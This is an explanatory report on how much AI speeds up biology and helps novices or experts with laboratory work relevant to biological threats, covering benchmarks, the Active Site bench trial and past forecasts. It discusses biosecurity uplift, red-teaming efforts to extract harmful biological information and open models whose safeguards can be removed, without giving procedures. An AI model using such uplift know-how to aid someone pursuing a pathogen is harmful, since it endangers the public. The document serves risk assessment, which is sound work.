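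A robot laboratory also needs an AI that can understand what happened in its experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test this with 100 routine tasks. Earlier benchmarks mostly used images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clearer than what scientists see every day. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo took the tasks from real experiments. The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still had some weaknesses. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can read results, and someone would still have to run the experiments that produce them.

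Some experts think physical lab work will take much longer to automate. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, points out that a robot would have to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct. He thinks robotics isn't close to that.

Tests outside biology partly support him. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 benchmark in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All of them could steer it around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping objects. Laboratory robots avoid much of this difficulty because engineers build them around standard containers in fixed positions.

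But robots can improve quickly. In a separate experiment, the company Robocurve asked GPT-6.2 Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms. Better control software raised its success rate from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10 and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Ten attempts at one task is a very small sample, but the experiment shows that a poor result can come from the software around a model.

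### What AI has done for biology so far

AlphaFold is the clearest case of AI greatly speeding up one part of biology. Scientists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold usually predicts it within minutes, and its public database contains more than 200 million predictions. Structural biologists now use it routinely, and its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

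Its effect on new medicines has been smaller, because knowing a protein's shape solves only one of the problems in drug development. Researchers also have to find out whether the protein causes the disease, and whether a drug that acts on it is safe. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are harmful. If finding the structure took 5% of the time needed to develop a drug, making it instantaneous would shorten the whole process by 5%.

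In OpenAI's example of what remains difficult, researchers studying a protein linked to cancer compared two similar compounds. One blocked the protein at a lower dose, while the other entered cells more readily and broke down more slowly in a test with liver enzymes. The researchers could not have worked out from the protein's shape which compound would make the better medicine.

More recently, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested around 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. AI clearly helped, because designing so many genomes by hand would have been extremely slow, but the team still had to make and test every candidate to find the few that worked.

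Chan and colleagues cite later work which found that the model's successful designs stayed close to known sequences. They also note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human disease agent from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works. Longer stretches of AI-written DNA often lack the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein and designing a living organism are separate achievements, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the next.

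In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that both supporters and critics of AI biology use as evidence. Scripps News reports that the company asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed an odd repeating pattern beside one enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei suggested that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

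Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for that kind of analysis. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Anthropic's scientists must still study the system in the laboratory at the usual pace. Suppose the search would have taken a person two months and the laboratory work takes ten. Reducing the search to a day would make the whole project about 1.2 times as fast.

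It is also unclear how much credit Claude deserves for the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding and that he shared it with Claude through a private account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction contributed more than the company's account suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is very good at searching for a needle in a haystack, especially when experts direct it.

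Even if Mestre is right about where the idea came from, the search was fast, so the dispute matters more for claims about autonomy than about speed. If AI needs leading biologists to tell it where to look and to recognise a good result, the number of such biologists will limit how much biology it can speed up.

### What limits progress now

Computers have made it much faster to design proteins and a few very simple viruses. For more complex organisms, models have too little data on which changes have which effects. AlphaFold worked so well partly because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and storing them in a consistent form. Few other areas of biology have comparable data, and most of what is missing would have to come from new experiments.

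That makes physical work the most important limit in much of biology today, although AI's weak judgement about which experiments to run is also a limit. Better judgement could come soon, since it requires no new equipment. Building enough automated laboratories would take longer, and experiments would still involve some waiting. An intelligence explosion in 2028 might therefore speed up computational biology within months, but animal research only over several years.

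If self-improving AI sped up biology, it would add to biological risk mainly by helping someone trying to create a new disease agent, since a known one requires no discoveries. That person would face many of the same limits as honest scientists, including failed designs, missing data and slow experiments, and would probably have fewer colleagues and worse equipment.

Drugs and vaccines, however, must also be safe and go through human trials. Suppose a new vaccine needs one year of design, two years of laboratory work and four years of trials. If AI makes the design instantaneous and the laboratory work four times faster, the total falls from 7 years to 4.5, about 1.6 times as fast. A harmful project that needed the same design and laboratory work but no trials would go six times as fast. This comparison assumes that the harmful project has laboratories as good as the vaccine developer's,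 which only a state or a very well-equipped group is likely to have.

The four years of trials aren't fixed either. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to emergency approval in less than a year, because governments paid for manufacturing in advance and developers ran different stages of testing at the same time. Other defences, such as cleaner indoor air, need no drug trials.

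## Do AI systems help people do laboratory work they could not do before?

A beginner trying to use a known disease agent would need help with laboratory work that trained biologists know how to do. AI models now outscore most specialists on written questions about such work, and they help beginners a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, they gave beginners at most a modest advantage, and possibly none.

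These studies measure different things. A test of a model on its own doesn't measure uplift, because nobody is using the model. A trial at a computer measures uplift only in the quality of people's answers and plans. A trial in a laboratory can show whether their experiments work, but it still leaves out most of what an attack would require.

### Questions about failed experiments

SecureBio, the non-profit whose researchers think inexperience offers little protection, developed the best-known test of models, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and no others.

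Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took. They could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in early 2025. It outperformed 94% of the virologists, and according to METR (2026) it did so even on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

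The strict marking exaggerates these differences. Suppose every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the virologist would get all five right on about 22% of questions (0.74⁵). With 85% accuracy on each statement, the score would be 44%, and with 90% it would be 59%. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists by judging 11 more statements in every hundred correctly, which is a real advantage but not a twofold difference in skill.

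The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), using its own private questions, also finds that models beat experts at solving laboratory problems. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts scored 44% on the biology questions and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of experiments. The result depends on the test, though. On ProtocolQA, which asks about faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored about ten percentage points below experts in 2026.

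A model could do very well on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and still be of little use to a beginner. Whoever writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms, while a beginner whose cells are dying has to work out which details matter, ask about them, and judge whether the answer makes sense.

### Beginners at a computer

Early planning studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from AI, but they used much weaker models. OpenAI's study was also so small that a gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among biologists with doctorates could have been due to chance. In a similar test of attack planning that Anthropic ran in 2025, AI helped beginners somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

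Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on a wider range of tasks. They gave 57 biology beginners work from eight benchmarks, including the VCT. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with several leading large language models (LLMs) and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks either with or without AI.

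Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI were about three and a half times as accurate and still got most of the answers wrong. The odds ratio is consistent with that rise, because multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, or 18% accuracy.

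On the VCT, the beginners' average rose from 5.1% without AI to 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks with expert scores. But Zhang and colleagues gave the beginners up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. If VCT questions had five statements each, the two scores would correspond to judging 77% and 74% of the statements correctly, a small difference. The beginners' VCT scores also come from only ten people. The comparison between using AI and using the internet alone is more convincing, because the same people did much worse without AI.

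The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a test of molecular biology, people with AI scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to AI tended to score higher. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, people with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%, though a few participants had found some of the questions online.

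AI made no clear difference on a long virology task for which every participant received the most relevant scientific paper. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, some of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping people find the right source.

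Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but the participants were answering test questions, and a model might respond differently to someone who openly wanted a weapon.

AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a laboratory procedure in virology. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of people succeeded without AI, this ratio would imply that about 34% succeeded with it, and if 50% did, about 82%. AISI marked the instructions against a checklist and tested some of the AI-written ones in a laboratory, which gives some evidence that the marks reflect whether the instructions work. However, the result measures success at writing a workable procedure, which is easier than carrying it out.

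### The first trials at the bench

In late 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, published a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory spent three days trying to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

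Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. This threefold difference is weak evidence of uplift, because if AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt, which brings the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the internet group's total as three.

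Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what a beginner could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a way to learn how to run better ones. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and use video, but its answers repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

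AISI has also run laboratory studies, and reports that beginners with AI can succeed at hard tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no results for a comparison group without AI, so this evidence can't show how much the model helped. The people who used the model more may also have been more determined and worked harder at the bench, which could explain why they succeeded more often.

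### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit research organisation in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied biological subjects.

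Participants worked for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, they represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but couldn't ask other people for help.

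The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

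| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with a success rate of 5.2% compared with 6.6% in the group without AI. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

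AI seemed most useful for growing cells. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among regular attenders. The second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and AI could have affected who stayed. The AI group also completed the cell task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

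Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks. For 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

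If the trial had lasted longer, that progress might have led to more completed tasks, or it might still have stopped at the same difficult steps.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Forecasters in a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute expected lower success rates, but even these were far higher than the actual rates. With only nine successes among 153 people, one or two more in either group would have changed the result noticeably.

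If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group, or nine or ten people instead of four, would have completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with such a low success rate would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and a tripling 73% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group.

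Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three central tasks together, the same statistical model gave a factor of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Both estimates suggest some benefit, but both intervals also include no effect or a lower success rate with AI.

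This combined analysis uses more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for success at one to help predict success at another. AI clearly helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, so an average may not describe either task well.

The upper limit is more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is reasonable for mid-2025 models and for beginners with about 150 hours in a well-equipped laboratory. The trial is much weaker evidence against smaller effects. If 6.6% of beginners could succeed with the internet and AI raised that rate by a factor of 1.42, about 9.4% could succeed with AI, or nearly three more people in every hundred.

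A participant who completed all three central tasks still wouldn't have made a weapon. They also hadn't necessarily shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the procedures and let people do the tasks separately. We can't infer from these omissions whether AI's effect would be larger or smaller in a real project. A model might be very useful for planning and buying equipment, or it might make mistakes at those stages too.

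More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. This supports SecureBio's argument that beginners can learn some laboratory skills quickly. Far fewer people completed the DNA and virus tasks, which suggests the barrier varies greatly between tasks.

### How much of the failure was bad advice?

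Beginners might fail because they lack manual skill or because AI gives them wrong instructions. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND tried to separate these causes by comparing the trial participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks.

Before starting the physical work in the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the physical work.

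But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

So only 29 of the 56 people used an approach that could work. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. Many people in the trial failed before their manual skill could make a difference.

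Better advice could have helped considerably. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the success rate for the whole AI group from 16% to 32%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful at the bench. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the others would have made a different mistake.

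People in the internet group, who had no AI, completed the DNA task at least as often as people with AI, so they must have had some way of finding a workable approach. Bad advice from AI can explain why it gave its users no advantage, but not why so many people without it also failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that models from mid-2025 handled badly written questions much less well. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they didn't measure that uplift, because no beginners used the newer models in a laboratory. Correct answers about the DNA may only help more people reach the next difficulty. Even for this task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach didn't succeed, and the virus task might still have stopped many of the others.

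SecureBio also has a stake in the dispute over tacit knowledge. The notebooks are still better evidence than the original count of requested materials, but it would be useful for researchers without a stake to repeat the analysis. A new trial would test its prediction directly.

### Why high test scores didn't carry over

Several of the models in Active Site's trial could already outperform virologists on written tests. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner who follows such an answer may order the wrong material, spend days on the experiment and then not know which decision made it fail.

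Trusting AI helps only when the model is right, and beginners are badly placed to tell when it is. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to favor deferring to AI, but people did better by deferring on those tests because the models were usually stronger than they were. In the DNA task, a participant who trusted a wrong answer would have done better to question it.

Some participants also made little use of what the models could do. The heaviest user in Active Site's trial exchanged about 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) with the models, while others used hardly any. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph of their cells might have helped a model identify a problem. But neither heavy use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. AISI reports a different result from its own studies, and Active Site's trial had too few successes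 at other tasks to establish whether using the models more helps.

Beginners may also need to see a technique performed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These opinions don't measure how useful AI was, but they fit the difference between reading about laboratory work and doing it.

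Laboratory work is also a long series of steps, while a test question usually deals with one problem. If a task had 20 steps and a person had a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing it without a mistake would be 12%. At 95% per step, it would be 36%. People in the trial could try again, so mistakes would reduce their chances of success by less than this. But good advice about one step may have little effect on the final result if several others are still likely to fail.

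These explanations have different implications for newer models. If the models' wrong answers were the main problem, models that score 60% on the VCT should help beginners more than models that scored 44%. If beginners couldn't ask good questions, practice with AI or a better interface might help even without a better model. If beginners mainly lacked physical skill, higher scores on written tests might make little difference.

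In an account published by METR, a researcher who worked on the trial wants to run similar trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. So far, there is only one large trial to compare with the test scores. A second trial, with newer models and the same tasks, could show how much laboratory performance improves when those scores rise. Part of the difficulty is that new models come out quickly. Four new frontier models appeared while the first trial was running.

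METR's researcher thinks it is harder to find people who can organise a trial like Active Site's than to find the money. The trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost about $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

### Trained biologists

Anthropic's system cards contain the main published evidence on whether recent models help trained biologists. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus and scored 1.97 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, so scores were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

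The two factors don't show that uplift fell between the models, because the tasks and participants may have differed. A higher score without AI also limits how large the factor can be. If biologists score 0.6 without AI, a perfect score of 1 with AI would be an uplift of only 1.67 times.

These trials suggest that AI can help people who already have years of training. But the participants wrote plans, and a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic's assessors didn't consider even the best Mythos Preview plans fully workable. Anthropic ran these trials on its own products, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

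Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, or one that gives people models released in 2026. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from beginners using older models, and the best evidence on recent models comes from written work. Neither shows how much a current model would help someone who already knows how to run experiments.

METR's researcher expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams of busy specialists, and work on new designs has no established procedure to judge success against. Trials of research that could also help build a weapon would need stricter oversight. A first trial could avoid some of these problems by giving experienced biologists harmless but unfamiliar experiments, with and without AI, and measuring how many they complete and how long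 they take.

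## How earlier forecasts of AI in biology turned out

Most forecasts about AI and dangerous biology were too vague to check, though some gave dates that have now passed. We can grade a forecast only if it named something measurable and gave a date or a number, and if somebody has since measured it.

Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute meet that standard. In the first, forecasters underestimated AI, expecting it to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the second, they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial by a wide margin.

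| Who and when | Forecast (median) | Test that settles it | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, December 2024 to February 2025 | AI matches the best of five teams of virologists after 2030 | VCT | OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025 | More than five years too late |
| 77 forecasters, before the Active Site results | 12% of beginners complete the three central tasks with the internet alone | Active Site's trial | 6.6% | Too high |
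| The same 77 | 27% complete them with AI | Active Site's trial | 5.2% | About five times too high |
| The 30 superforecasters among them | 8% without AI, 16% with it | Active Site's trial | 6.6% and 5.2% | Slightly too high without AI, three times too high with it |
| The 17 virologists among them | 30% without AI, 40% with it | Active Site's trial | 6.6% and 5.2% | Four to eight times too high |
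| 65 of the 77, after seeing the results | 7% complete the tasks with AI in 2026 | A repeat of the trial | No published repeat | Open |
| The same 65 | 11% complete them with AI in 2030 | A repeat of the trial | Not yet due | Open |

### Matching the virologists

The summary of the first survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the panel's median date only as "after 2030". The median forecast was therefore at least five and a half years too late, and perhaps much more, since most experts expected the capabilities on the institute's list to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

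Part of the panel's mistake was to give a distant date for something an existing model could do or nearly do. OpenAI was already testing o3 while the panel was answering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, in December 2024, though the version released in April may have been somewhat different.

The panel also had to guess how well the virologists would score, because the institute measured that only after the survey. A respondent could have judged AI's progress correctly but overestimated the virologists' scores.

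Later results make it hard to attribute the panel's error to a chance result from o3. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperform human experts on the test. By November 2026, a model called Beam could score 52%, compared with about 21% for experts, and only tie for third place among 13 models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Even if we disregard o3 and count from the models of May 2026, which scored up to 61%, the panel's forecast was more than four years too late.

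The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI has probably reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most of the forecast dates fall between 2030 and 2040, so the only forecasts that anyone can settle by 2026 are those for capabilities that arrived early. These cases therefore don't show that the panel was too cautious across the whole list. No one can tell yet whether the other capabilities will arrive on time, late or never, and testing some of them requires trials with human participants, which take much longer to run than a written test.

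### Protein structures before and after CASP14

The most famous surprise in AI and biology came in November 2020, at the fourteenth round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 according to how much of the protein is in the right place, and they regard a score of about 90 as roughly comparable to a laboratory measurement.

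On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016. It rose to just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold, and to 87 in 2020 with a redesigned version. Across all proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was above 92.

Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, said at the time that this had happened decades before many people in the field would have predicted. His remark is good evidence that biologists were surprised, but the table omits it because he made it after the result and named no specific forecast.

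How surprising the result was also depends on when a person made the prediction. Scores had improved slowly for years before 2018, and someone looking at that record could reasonably have expected decades more work. Someone who extended the rise from 2016 to 2018 would have predicted nearly 80 for 2020, fairly close to the actual score. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AlphaFold would soon transform the supply of new medicines would have been too optimistic.

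### Predicting how beginners would do

For its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They knew the trial's design but not its results.

Their forecast for the group with AI was clearly too high. If 27% of such beginners could complete the three tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. The superforecasters' 16% is also hard to reconcile with the result, since it would produce four or fewer successes in about one such trial in 300. The forecast for the group without AI is more defensible, because at a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time.

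Hong and colleagues had made the same kind of mistake when planning their own trial, so outsiders' ignorance of the details can't be the whole explanation.

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away, but this ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. The institute tested whether the virologists' guesses differed from everyone else's by more than chance would explain, and the p-values were 0.065 for the group with AI and 0.179 for the group without it. For the superforecasters against both kinds of expert combined, they were 0.239 and 0.727 respectively. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the institute repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is only suggestive.

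The institute's ranking of survey respondents on 12 questions with known answers supports the same conclusion. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with none of the 17 virologists. If the virologists had been as good as everyone else, the chance of that would be about 1.5%. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the 12 questions all related to one trial, so a person who was too optimistic about one answer was probably too optimistic about several. The institute also describes its choice of the top 20% as the cutoff as arbitrary.

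Virologists did worse at predicting virology, but most of their error had nothing to do with AI. They overestimated the success rate with AI by about 35 percentage points, but they also overestimated the rate without AI by 23. They seem to have thought that beginners with a laboratory and an internet connection would manage fairly well. They may have forgotten how long the work took them to learn, or imagined students with a supervisor nearby. The survey provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

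The ranking changes if we grade the forecasters on uplift, meaning how much AI multiplies the success rate, instead of on the success rates themselves. The virologists' two medians imply a factor of 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33, the superforecasters' a factor of 2, and the whole sample's a factor of 2.25. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the three central tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists were almost exactly right, though probably by luck, and the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical virologist believed. All three implied factors fall within the interval, so the trial refuted the groups' forecasts of how many beginners would succeed but not their implied estimates of uplift.

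After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials. The median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of the group with AI would succeed, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of five successes would fall in that range. This close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because the respondents had just seen the same trial result and each other's forecasts.

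The median forecast for 2030 was 11%, with half of the answers between 8% and 15%. These forecasts have not been resolved, and repeating the study once at the same size might not resolve them. If the true rate were 7%, there would be between one and ten successes about 98% of the time, a range that includes the eight or nine typical of an 11% rate. A much higher result would be informative. If 20 of the 77 succeeded, the forecasters would have overestimated AI in 2025 and then underestimated it a year later. SecureBio and RAND researchers found that 2026 models avoid several of the earlier mistakes, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

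### Warnings from 2023

Some of the most quoted forecasts can't go in the table, because the verdict depends on which test the reader chooses.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) described six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. Anthropic concluded that AI's help to an attacker was probably small but growing fairly fast. It worried that unmitigated risks might be "actualized in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", which means between July 2025 and July 2026.

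Judged by written tests, Anthropic's forecast was right and even slightly cautious, since o3 outscored the virologists in April 2025. Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 supports much the same conclusion. But in that case Anthropic was judging its own forecast, and it said only that it could not rule out the dangerous capability, which is weaker than finding that the capability had arrived.

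In Active Site's trial, by contrast, beginners got no large benefit from using AI models. The trial began just before the two-year mark and used models without the usual biological filters, which is close to Anthropic's condition that nobody had mitigated the risk. By this test, the models did not yet pose the predicted danger after two years. Nobody has published a similar trial of the models released in the third year.

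No known epidemic has been caused with AI's help, but this doesn't refute Anthropic's warning, because the company and its competitors added safeguards. Such a warning is nearly impossible to prove wrong, since a disaster would confirm it and the safeguards could explain the absence of one. Models that people can download and modify weaken that explanation because their users can remove the safeguards, though such models have usually been less capable than the best commercial ones.

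Anthropic proposed that researchers repeatedly measure how much faster people can work towards causing harm with AI than with, say, a search engine. The forecast would be much easier to judge if anyone had run that experiment on the models of 2023 and each year since.

Amodei gave a Senate subcommittee a more specific forecast a day before Anthropic published its post (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that systems two to three years later would "fill in all the missing pieces", unless developers added appropriate safeguards.

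Amodei extrapolated from three trends: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or between about 180- and 8,000-fold over three years. Amodei offered no rule for converting this forecast about computing into missing steps in biology, so after a thousandfold increase AI might be able to supply every step or still be unable to supply the hardest one.

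The word "all" makes this a demanding claim, and Amodei's later writing is probably the fairest evidence on it. In January 2026, two and a half years after the testimony, he thought that models without safeguards were only approaching that point, so by his account the prediction had nearly come true. Even the best plans from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trial had flaws, which also suggests that some pieces were still missing. Amodei also raised a wider worry with the Senate, that AI would greatly increase the number of people with the technical ability to carry out a large attack, but nobody counted those people in 2023 or has counted them since.

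Amodei also put no number on "substantial risk". If he meant 20%, the event had an 80% chance of not happening, so its absence would tell us almost nothing about his judgement, whereas if he meant 90%, its absence would be a bad miss. His testimony looks false when people shorten it to "AI bioweapons within three years", but it is hard to say what would have made the full version, with its conditions, false.

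### Thresholds and lifespans

A forecast posted on an internet forum in 2025 was more precise about timing. The writer expected that AI could help experts before it could help novices, and gave late 2025 as the median date for AI that could help a novice acquire and use a known biological weapon.

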